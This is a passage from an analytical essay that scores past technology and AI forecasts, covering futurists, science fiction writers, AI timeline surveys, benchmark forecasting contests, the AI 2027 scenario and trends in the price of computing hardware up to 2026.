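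Even a pass rate of 48 per cent is low compared with what trends in computer hardware allow. Farmer and Lafond's results imply a typical error of 3.6 years for a transistor forecast made 20 years ahead, and the rule allows an error of six years. If errors are normally distributed, about 90 per cent of such forecasts would pass. The typical error for memory chips is 6.4 years, so about 65 per cent of those forecasts would pass.

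Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were about as likely to be too early as too late, and so did Mullins. This seems to contradict the common impression, repeated in the post *Futurism's Track Record*, that futurists are too optimistic about dates. But researchers can measure an error in years only for events that have happened. A forecast of fusion power by 1986 has no final error yet, so researchers leave it out of the average. The most optimistic forecasts are the most likely to be left out.

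### From invention to widespread use

*Futurism's Track Record* also suggests that futurists are fairly good at predicting what will be technically possible, but poor at predicting which products will sell and how they will change society. This impression comes from wide reading rather than measurement. An audit of MIT's magazine *Technology Review* supports the claim about products.

In most years from 2001, the editors of *MIT Technology Review* picked ten technologies that "will soon have a profound impact on the economy". Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, looked up sales for the 40 they chose in 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005. Only four had markets above $10 billion by about 2015: data mining, smart power grids, biometrics and distributed storage. Fourteen had markets below $100 million, and seven were too vague for him to find any figures.

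Funk also listed eight technologies the editors had missed that had passed $10 billion by 2015, including smartphones ($400 billion) and cloud computing ($175 billion). He thought the editors had relied too much on university researchers, who see new technology as coming from scientific discoveries. These eight and the four successes all grew out of cheaper electronics and faster internet connections. A forecaster who had followed those trends and asked what they would make affordable might have done better, though Funk did not test this.

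Funk's test is harsh, because a technology can matter without large sales, and some technologies need more than 10 to 14 years to reach them. *Technology Review* picked natural language processing in 2001. Funk found sales of between $1 billion and $5 billion, so it failed his test. Language models have since created a far larger market, so the editors were right about the technology but expected its impact too early.

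Medical forecasts did well on a much more lenient test. *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations* (Shekelle and Goldman, 2018) describes panels that met in 2001 and estimated how likely new treatments and tests for Alzheimer's disease and heart disease were to be in wide use by 2021. In 2017 and 2018, new panels that included some of the original members judged 15 of 17 forecasts close to correct or at least correct in direction.

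The original panel had given each of the five Alzheimer's innovations a 40 per cent chance or less. None was on course to arrive by 2021, and the judges counted this in the forecasters' favour as long as research was continuing. Like Brooks's "no earlier than" dates, these forecasts were easy to get right if progress was slow. The heart panel made one bold forecast and was wrong. It was certain that magnetic resonance scans would replace the usual method of imaging the heart's arteries, which uses a catheter. The panels also missed three important innovations, including the replacement of heart valves through a catheter.

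### Predictions by science fiction writers

People seldom keep and score predictions unless the forecaster is already known for being right or spectacularly wrong. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, tried to avoid this bias by choosing the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for something other than forecasting. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to score their non-fiction predictions. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) reports that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

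Arb searched about a third of the three men's non-fiction and rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to base it on). The table covers predictions for at least 30 years ahead and omits ambiguous cases. "Difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

| Writer | All predictions | What technology could do | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% of 52 | 73% of 15 | 48% of 21 |
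| Clarke | 47% of 277 | 51% of 167 | 58% of 24 |
| Heinlein | 32% of 60 | 41% of 34 | 6% of 17 |

If ambiguous cases counted as wrong, the scores for all predictions would fall to 35, 40 and 28 per cent. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky found Asimov the most impressive. In 1964 Asimov expected that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and books on their phone screens. But he also expected vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Heinlein got only one of 17 difficult predictions right.

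Karnofsky wanted to know whether people should take long-range forecasts about AI seriously. He argued that writers such as Asimov and Clarke were mostly guessing, so forecasters who spend thousands of hours on evidence and arguments should do at least as well. Kahn and Wiener's record casts some doubt on this, because they drew on five years of institute research and scored about 45 per cent, almost the same as Asimov and Clarke. Their predictions may have been harder, but nobody has rated both sets on the same scale. Karnofsky is more convincing when he separates accuracy from confidence. A forecaster who is right 45 per cent of the time about surprising developments is useful, provided they do not claim to be right 90 per cent of the time.

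Arb's scores are weak evidence about timing. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb assigned each one the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. The scores also depend on the judge. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model score ten predictions from a newspaper article by Asimov that Arb had also scored. The model agreed with Arb on seven, and its scores were generally harsher.

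Spicer cites Luu as a critic in the debate over whether such subjective scores are informative. Luu leaves out anything that only "may" happen, a rule that would remove some of Arb's entries. In 1960, for example, Clarke wrote that "one can imagine, perhaps before the end of this century", huge factories extracting metals from the sea. Arb marked this wrong, but Clarke had not said that it would happen. Leaving out such remarks would not always lower a writer's score, but it would limit the test to things the writer claimed.

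### The results side by side

The table runs roughly from the most lenient test to the strictest, with the forecasts for 2009 to 2020 at the end.

| Forecasts | Scored by | Years ahead | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's and heart disease | Panels convened by Shekelle and Goldman | 20 | Roughly right, including low chances of things that did not happen | 88% |
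| Military information technology | Kott and Perconti | 20–30 | Exists somewhere, with partial credit | 87% |
| Military physical technology | Kott and Perconti | 20–30 | Same | 65% |
| Computers and communication | Albright | 33 | Arrived by 2000 | About 80% |
| All of Kahn and Wiener's list | Albright | 33 | Same | About 45% |
| Science fiction writers, all subjects | Arb Research | 30 or more | Came true, ambiguous cases left out | 32–47% |
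| Technology | Fye and colleagues | 1–10 | Date within 30% of horizon | 38–39% |
| Technology | Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | Same | 14% |
| Technology | Mullins | 10 or more | Same | 37% |
| Economy | Mullins | 10 or more | Same | 18% |
| *Technology Review*'s picks | Funk | 10–14 | Market above $10 billion | 10% |
| Kurzweil on 2009 | Armstrong's two groups | 10 | True or weakly true | 30–42% |
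| Kurzweil on 2019 | Armstrong's volunteers | 20 | Same | 24% |
| Kaku on 2020 | Luu | 23 | Luu's judgement | 3–6% |

These percentages are not directly comparable, partly because some forecasters chose easier questions than others. Arb rated the difficulty of predictions, and Heinlein's score fell from 32 per cent to 6 per cent when only the difficult ones were counted. None of the other studies in the table adjusts for difficulty.

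Researchers also differ in how they treat vague or unchecked predictions. Albright kept "new techniques for keeping physically fit" on the list, and his judges disagreed about it more than about most other items. Kott and Perconti removed vague statements before scoring. Funk could not find data for seven of the 40 picks but kept all 40 in the denominator. Mullins checked only 435 of 761 usable forecasts and found that 35 per cent of those were right. The success rate for all 761 could be anywhere from 20 to 63 per cent, depending on how many of the unchecked forecasts were right.

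Lenient judging can raise a forecaster's score as much as good forecasting can. Hines reports that he and his colleagues rated their own forecasts about 67 per cent accurate, and Kurzweil gave his predictions for 2009 a score of 86 per cent. Famous predictions also give a distorted picture of accuracy, because people go back to old predictions that turned out well. In 2014, newspapers praised Asimov's 1964 essay as remarkably accurate, but he was right less than half the time across all the predictions that Arb scored.

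Omissions cost nothing either, so the editors of *Technology Review* would have had the same 10 per cent if smartphones had never existed.

### How the forecasts for 2020 compare

Kurzweil's accuracy was unremarkable for dated forecasts. His predictions for 2009 did about as well as other forecasts made ten years ahead. His score for 2019, 24 per cent, lies between the 14 and 37 per cent found for technology forecasts made more than ten years ahead. The scoring rules differed, but not in a way that obviously favours Kurzweil or the other forecasters. Armstrong's volunteers gave his predictions no extra years to come true, but they accepted ones that were only weakly true.

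Kurzweil's forecasts look much worse than the military ones, which were made at about the same time for almost the same year. Part of the difference is that the military forecasters mostly predicted that a system would exist, whereas Kurzweil often predicted that people would use something routinely. Computerised tables and clothes existed in 2019, so Kott and Perconti's judges would probably have given him credit for them.

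The choice of rule does not explain all of it. Forecasters usually do best in computing, but Kurzweil lost points in that field on nanotube circuits and virtual touch, which needed new physical inventions. His failures in medicine are less unusual, since on Kahn and Wiener's list no more than 50 per cent of the forecasts were right in any field outside computers and communication.

Kaku has the lowest score in the table, but it rests on a very small sample. "The Long Boom" did somewhat better. Four of 13 dated claims from it were right or came true early, and three of those were about computing or communication. Its growth forecast was wrong, which is normal for economic forecasts. They had the lowest success rate of any subject in Mullins's study. However, more than half of the economic forecasts she checked came from scenarios, the method Schwartz and Leyden used, so the economy may be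 no harder to forecast than other subjects when forecasters use better methods.

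## How accurate forecasts of AI have been

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. In 1985 no machine could tidy a room or hold an ordinary conversation. Sceptics still cite Simon's claim when someone predicts that machine intelligence will arrive soon. Since 2021, however, forecasters have often underestimated how well AI would score on particular tests.

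Not everyone shared Simon's optimism in 1965. Armstrong recalled in a talk that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed at about the same time that AI had nearly reached its limit. Dreyfus was as wrong as Simon, but people quote his mistake less often. Armstrong contrasted him with the Dartmouth conference of 1956, which he said had basically predicted human-level AI, or something close to it, from a few months' work. That is a little unfair to the organisers, whose proposal promised only a significant advance on some of the problems.

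### The collected dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for patterns in predictions about AI. Two researchers had searched the literature and found 257 such predictions since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, usually the midpoint of a range or the year the forecaster gave an even chance.

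Two people's predicted dates were often fifty years apart. Yet 34 of the 95 predictions were for dates between 16 and 25 years ahead, as Simon's was. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 clustered in much the same way. One explanation is that predicting a date about twenty years off makes a researcher's work sound important without much risk of being proved wrong before retirement.

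Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly. Experts judge best when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, and people forecasting when human-level AI will arrive have neither advantage. How predictable its arrival is also depends on whether AI needs only steady work or new ideas as well. Managers can estimate fairly well how long steady work will take, but mathematicians seldom try to guess when someone will solve a famous problem. Armstrong and Sotala's example was the Riemann hypothesis, which AI helped to prove in November 2026. Forecasts based on hardware parity assume that AI needs only steady work.

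Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result, that experts' predicted dates looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their data had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column recording how people arrived at their dates, and taken the label "expert authority" to mean the forecaster was an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recalculated the figures for four groups.

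| Group | Date 10–25 years ahead | Date more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but their forecasts clearly differ. The people most involved in building human-level AI expected it soonest and outsiders expected it latest, though the table does not show who was right.

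### Do forecasters hope to be saved?

Forecasters might choose early dates because they hope that machine intelligence will save them from dying. In 2007, Kevin Kelly of *Wired* gave the name "Maes-Garreau law" to the idea that people predict a welcome technology will arrive in the last years of their own lives. He named it after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces the law to Maes's collection of predictions that people would copy their minds into computers. The dates reportedly matched the forecasters' seventieth birthdays, but nobody kept the data.

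Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been scattered evenly over the thirty years on either side, about 17 per cent would have fallen in that range. AI Impacts also found practically no correlation (−0.017) between forecasters' ages and the number of years they predicted until AI. Under the law, the correlation should be strongly negative, because a forecaster aged 30 would expect AI to take about forty years longer than one aged 70 would.

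The law may still hold for forecasts of copying minds, which would help a dying forecaster more directly than human-level AI would. The evidence points to other reasons for early forecast dates for AI.

### Who makes predictions, and who records them

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is a cleaned-up version of the collection that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute commissioned. It leaves out duplicates, survey averages and claims about narrower kinds of AI, and has 65 predictions instead of 95. The median prediction implies that human-level AI will be more likely than not by 2037.

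Predictions made before and after 2000 put machine intelligence a similar number of years away, so the expected date moved later over time, as Platt had complained. The six oldest predictions, all made before 1980, were each more optimistic than the overall median of 30 years. For predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2030 among futurists, 2033 among AGI researchers, 2051 among other AI researchers and 2101 among everyone else.

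AI Impacts attributes part of this spread to selection. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to go into AI, and those who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to specialise in it. *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that this bias makes AGI researchers' forecasts up to two decades earlier than those of other AI researchers, but acknowledges that AGI researchers may simply know more.

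Predictions of early dates are also more likely to be published. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the others will have no reason to, so a search of the books will find only early dates. In a real case, Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass for human in conversation (the Turing test) by 2029. The original collection included Kurzweil's prediction but not Kapor's. Surveys are less affected by these problems, and they give later dates than public statements by similar people, by less than a decade on AI Impacts' rough estimate.

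A 1973 poll shows how unrepresentative the published dates could be. The British researcher Donald Michie asked people working in or around AI when machines would reach the level of an adult human. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* gives the answers of 63 experts. Seventeen chose twenty years or less, 20 chose fifty years, and 26 chose more than fifty. Nearly three-quarters therefore avoided Simon's mistake of expecting such machines within twenty years. Fifty years meant 2023, which now looks somewhat early but not foolish. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each survey to a single date, so a poll of this size counted no more than one enthusiast's prediction.

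Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, AI researchers' date for machines able to do every task moved towards the AGI researchers' 2033 and away from the outsiders' 2101. So far, correcting for the specialists' optimism would have made their dates a worse guide to later opinion, so that optimism does not justify adding two decades to every specialist's date.

### Contests on test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest that avoided most of these problems. Everyone answered the same questions, and the first forecasts could be checked within a year. Through the platform Hypermind, he paid professional forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would reach on each of four tests by the end of June in each of the next four years. One test, MATH, consists of mathematics competition problems, and the best system in 2021 got 6.9 per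 cent of them right. Another, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions from school to postgraduate level.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were both far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, notes that the record MATH score came out on the day the question closed. If it had come out a day later, the forecasters would have looked much better, even though AI progress would have been the same.

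Hypermind's website prevented some forecasters from giving wide enough ranges, but this does not explain the whole error. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, which used a tool without that limit. Samotsvety gave AI only about a one-in-four chance of exceeding the June 2022 score even in 2026. AI researchers were probably no better. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond any existing system.

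Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports a score of 69.6 per cent on MATH, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and an MMLU score at the 66th percentile. When he checked his reasoning, he found that he had identified most of the sources of improvement but had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. Two results are limited evidence, but they suggest that a year of feedback and a written argument can help a specialist forecast.

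### The tournament of 2022

In 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters made forecasts about threats to humanity and the technologies behind them in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

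| Outcome by mid-2025 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school mathematicians. Better language models explain all four surprises, so these forecasting failures were not independent. Even so, the superforecasters did worse than the AI experts on every question.

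Outside AI, both superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about some technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend.

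Other crowds have done better on AI. Steinhardt ranked users of the forecasting site Metaculus about level with himself, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and then Hypermind. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reviewed a Metaculus tournament on AI progress and found no evidence that the crowd had overestimated or underestimated progress overall. It also found no strong evidence that forecasts for about two years ahead were less accurate than those for under a year.

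People who volunteer predictions still tend to expect advances too early, even over short periods. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and rates it mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025. That did not happen, but AI solved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, less than a year after the deadline.

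The Forecasting Research Institute announced its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in November 2025 with 339 experts. Many of the panel's questions concern 2030 or later, so most of its forecasts can't be scored yet.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends more tournaments on events six to 24 months away, partly to find out whose long-range forecasts deserve more weight. This is sensible, but in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risks to humanity by 2100. Accuracy on short-range questions may therefore be little help in judging whose long-range forecasts are right.

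### AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a scenario detailed enough to score against events, in which AI takes over the work of AI research during 2027 and becomes far more capable than people. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later.

Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the first part of the AI 2027 story with what had happened. The table uses its figures.

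| Prediction | In the scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The graders, who were assessing their own predictions, concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They chose to average over categories of prediction, which gave a less favourable result than counting the 15 predictions individually. The individual predictions have a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent, but seven of them are about computing power.

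They also found a mistake in a graph they had published. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the longest programming tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete reliably. By this measure, AI was on pace with a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but at only 66 per cent of the pace shown on the graph.

Other forecasters made similar errors about 2025. Participants in the survey that Epoch AI helped to analyse expected the best system to score 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but it reached 81 per cent. They also expected the leading AI companies to earn only about half the revenue they did.

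The AI 2027 team moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median had shifted from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had thought the scenario too fast, admitted after a year that many of its specific predictions looked "scarily close" to reality. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a January forecast of the length of software tasks AI could complete that year. By early March, the forecast already looked too low.

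In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cited METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though METR would not have been surprised by any overall speedup from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Together these figures imply that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7 times, which is five months ahead of the scenario, but METR's wide range makes that lead very uncertain. All the forecasters in the update now expected AI to surpass the best human research teams during 2027.

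The scenario's central prediction remains open until the end of 2027. Revising forecasts often is reasonable when the evidence changes quickly, but a fair score would have to include the early dates, as with TechCast.

### Why the long-range and short-range records differ

Simon predicted human-level AI, while Steinhardt's forecasters predicted scores on MATH, a fixed set of problems with known answers. Researchers could raise those scores by training larger models and teaching them to write out their working. Human-level AI requires a huge range of abilities at once, including some for which nobody has a good test. So a system can score higher on a test than anyone forecast without bringing human-level AI much closer.

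The forecasts also had different horizons, from less than a year for Hypermind's forecasters to twenty years for Simon. Steinhardt could compare his 2021 expectations with the results and do better in 2022, but a researcher who makes a twenty-year forecast learns the result near the end of a career.

The change in spending on AI probably matters most. By Moravec's account, the computing power behind a typical AI program hardly grew during Simon's twenty years, so progress depended mainly on new ideas. In the 2020s, computing power grew very fast because companies paid for much larger training runs. A forecaster in 2021 had only a few weak scores on MATH to extrapolate from, all from before most of that growth.

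Forecasters in both periods may have made the same mistake of expecting the recent pace to continue. Simon expected fast progress after a decade of striking early programs, while the forecasters of 2021 expected slow progress after years of seeing AI fail at mathematics. If forecasters do tend to make this mistake, those who have now learned to expect fast progress will shift from underestimating it to giving dates that are too early when spending levels off.

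### Whether past false alarms count against a new date

Teams in the 2022 tournament cited the poor record of AI forecasts, including Kurzweil's, as a reason to expect advanced AI to arrive late. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the superforecasters' median date was 2060, while nine AI experts gave 2046. The question defined advanced AI as a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and quickly learn a difficult video game.

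These long-range answers were not very stable. In a survey after the tournament, about 38 per cent of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within fifty years, but only about 26 per cent gave it an even chance or better of arising by 2070, a deadline only two years earlier.

How far the old failures should count depends on how often people raise the alarm when nothing is coming. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

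new odds = old odds × (chance of an alarm if AI is near ÷ chance of an alarm if it is not)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of machine intelligence within ten years, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Then a well-known researcher announces that it is near. The announcement is 90 per cent likely if machine intelligence is near. But researchers have made similar announcements in most decades, so the announcement is 60 per cent likely even if machine intelligence is not near. It therefore raises the odds to 0.25 × 0.9/0.6 = 0.375, or a probability of 27 per cent.

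If false alarms were half as common, at 30 per cent, the same announcement would raise the probability to 43 per cent. Past false alarms make a new announcement less informative, but they do not make it evidence against the event. An announcement would lower the probability only if researchers raised the alarm less often when AI is near than when it is not. The initial 20 per cent already reflects the decades in which machine intelligence failed to arrive, so the reader should not count them again.

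The rate of false alarms also depends on what counts as an alarm. Individual researchers have been giving dates about twenty years ahead since the 1960s, so one more such date is weak evidence. The typical expert has expected machine intelligence within a generation much less often. In 1973 only 27 per cent of Michie's respondents put it within twenty years, so that poll was not a false alarm by the field as a whole. A large shift in a broad survey is therefore stronger evidence than a bold forecast by one person, however eminent.

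Progress on tests can raise the odds further, since Simon had no result like an Olympiad gold medal. If such a result were twice as likely when machine intelligence is near as when it is not, it would double the odds from 0.375 to 0.75, again a probability of 43 per cent. But the researcher in the example may have raised the alarm because of the medal, in which case the two are largely the same evidence and adjusting the odds for both would count it twice.

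Bayes' rule applies equally to reassuring claims that machine intelligence is far off or impossible. Some experts have made such claims in every decade, and would probably have made them whether or not it was near, so one more should not move the odds much either. Dreyfus made one in 1965, and people who dismissed the MATH benchmark as pointless were saying something similar shortly before AI solved half of it.

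## The cost and supply of computing up to 2026

Moravec and Kurzweil both predicted how much computing a fixed sum of money would buy, so anyone can check their hardware dates against shop prices. The result depends on what counts as an operation, because the way engineers make computers faster changed in the mid-2000s.

### From faster processors to more of them

Until the mid-2000s, new computers were faster mainly because their processors had higher clock rates, meaning they took more basic steps per second. Desktop processors went from about 0.45 billion steps per second in 1998 to 3.8 billion in 2004, doubling about every two years. In 2020 the fastest reached only about 5.3 billion.

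Heat was the obstacle. The power a chip uses is roughly

power = *C* × *V*² × *f*

where *C* is the electrical capacitance of the parts being switched, *V* the voltage and *f* the clock rate. As long as each generation of smaller transistors could run at a lower voltage, engineers could raise the clock rate without overheating the chip. By about 2004 they could not lower the voltage much further, because transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when switched off. Intel cancelled a Pentium 4 with a clock rate of 4 billion cycles that year.

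As transistors kept shrinking, more of them fit on a chip, and designers used the extra ones to build several processors, or cores, on the same chip. If a core runs 20 per cent slower at a voltage 20 per cent lower, its power falls to 0.8³ of the original, or about half. Two such cores use about as much power as the original and can do 1.6 times as much work. Graphics chips take this approach furthest, with thousands of simple cores.

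Extra cores speed up only work that can be divided among them. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores will make it more than ten times faster. This limit has little effect on neural networks because they consist mostly of independent multiplications and additions. Kurzweil anticipated this in his 1999 book, where he expected a parallel machine built for neural networks to match the brain by 2020 and an ordinary personal computer to do so by 2025. He preferred the earlier date because he thought most computing would be neural-network computing by then.

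### How fast prices fell

In 2015 Grace estimated that the price of computing fell tenfold about every four years, or halved about every 14 months. A billion operations a second cost about $3, compared with about $1 on Moravec's extended graph, so his forecast was still roughly on course.

Graphics chips improved more slowly. Epoch AI found that their operations per second per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for the chips used in machine learning. Over 20 years, doubling every 2.46 years gives a 280-fold improvement, compared with 100,000-fold at Grace's rate.

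Epoch AI found that the inflation-adjusted performance per dollar of chips sold to AI developers and data centres grew with a doubling time of 1.7 years between 2023 and 2025. It rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's new Blackwell chips, so a forecast extrapolated from either period alone would have been badly wrong.

These series also differ in how they treat the length of the numbers a chip processes. A 32-bit number has about seven significant decimal digits, while a 4-bit number can take at most 16 values. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits, so a chip can process more of them at once. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses only 32-bit operations, which makes chips of different ages comparable but leaves out gains from shorter formats. In *The computational performance of machine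 learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman gives that doubling time for 16-bit operations and reports further gains from new number formats and from tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers together. Epoch AI's series for 2023 to 2025 multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits, so that a chip doesn't score higher just for using shorter numbers.

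The choice of numerical precision can change a chip's measured speed more than a decade of progress does. NVIDIA's RTX 5080, a graphics card for home computers, does about 0.9 trillion operations a second with 64-bit numbers and 900 trillion with 4-bit ones. That thousandfold difference equals ten doublings, or 10 to 25 years of progress at the rates in this section and Moravec's. Supercomputer records, including those Bostrom used, are for 64-bit arithmetic. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes the resulting conflict for chip designers, since scientists need high precision and AI developers want speed.

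Advertised speeds can therefore mislead. NVIDIA lists the larger RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion operations a second using 4-bit numbers, and its predecessor, the RTX 4090, at 1,321 trillion using 8-bit numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* puts the like-for-like improvement at 27 per cent. The list price rose by 25 per cent, so after inflation a dollar bought about 8 per cent more computing than it had 27 months earlier.

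### Two graphics cards

The RTX 3080 came out in September 2020 at $699, according to Hexus' *GA102 as GeForce RTX 3080*. The RTX 5080 followed in January 2025 at $999, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*. It was still on sale in late 2026. The table gives peak speeds in trillions of operations per second, taken from NVIDIA's 2020 and 2025 specifications. The 2025 specifications list a higher 32-bit speed for the RTX 3080, but the card's clock rate and core count support the 2020 figure.

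| | RTX 3080 | RTX 5080 |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $699 | $999 |
| List price in 1998 dollars | About $440 | About $510 |
| 32-bit operations | 29.8 | 56.3 |
| 16-bit operations | 119 | 225 |
| 8-bit operations | 238 | 450 |
| 4-bit operations | 476 | 900 |
| Memory | 10 gigabytes | 16 gigabytes |
| Power | 320 watts | 360 watts |

The newer card is 1.9 times as fast at every precision in the table. After adjusting for inflation, it delivers only 1.6 times as many operations per dollar, which corresponds to a doubling time of more than six years.

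By late October 2026 the RTX 5080 cost $2,000, according to *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* (Stockton, 2026). That is a little under $1,000 in 1998 money, if consumer prices have slightly more than doubled since then. The next table shows how many operations per second $1,000 in 1998 money would buy at each price.

| Precision | RTX 3080, 2020 list price | RTX 5080, 2025 list price | RTX 5080, October 2026 price |
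|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1.7 × 10^12 | 0.9 × 10^12 |
| 32-bit | 6.8 × 10^13 | 1.1 × 10^14 | 5.8 × 10^13 |
| 16-bit | 2.7 × 10^14 | 4.4 × 10^14 | 2.3 × 10^14 |
| 8-bit | 5.4 × 10^14 | 8.8 × 10^14 | 4.6 × 10^14 |
| 4-bit | 1.1 × 10^15 | 1.8 × 10^15 | 9.2 × 10^14 |

A buyer in October 2026 got about 15 per cent less computing for the money than a buyer who paid the list price for an RTX 3080 six years earlier. Cards were scarce in 2020 and few people could get one at that price, so the comparison somewhat overstates the decline. The figures also leave out the rest of the computer, which costs several hundred dollars more, and use the chip's peak speed, which real programs seldom reach.

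### Moravec's threshold

Moravec expected $1,000 to buy 10^14 operations a second in the 2020s. At list price and with 32-bit numbers, the RTX 4090 came within 6 per cent of this in 2022, and the RTX 5080 passed it in January 2025. By October 2026 higher prices had put the RTX 5080 below the threshold. With 16-bit numbers, graphics cards passed it in 2018, or in 2019 if the chip has to add up the results at 32-bit precision.

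Moravec was counting the instructions of ordinary computers, though, which differ from a graphics chip's operations. Grace used a formula fitted to past computers to convert his 10^14 instructions into about 3 × 10^13 operations of the kind in the table. By that standard the RTX 3080 had more than twice the necessary power. But a 16-core desktop processor from 2020, running at 4 billion cycles a second and completing perhaps four instructions per core in each cycle, executes only about 2.5 × 10^11 instructions a second, or 1/400 of Moravec's figure. Moravec's date is right if parallel arithmetic counts. Counting it is reasonable because he had estimated the brain's power from vision programs, whose work is easy to divide among many processors.

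### Kurzweil's threshold

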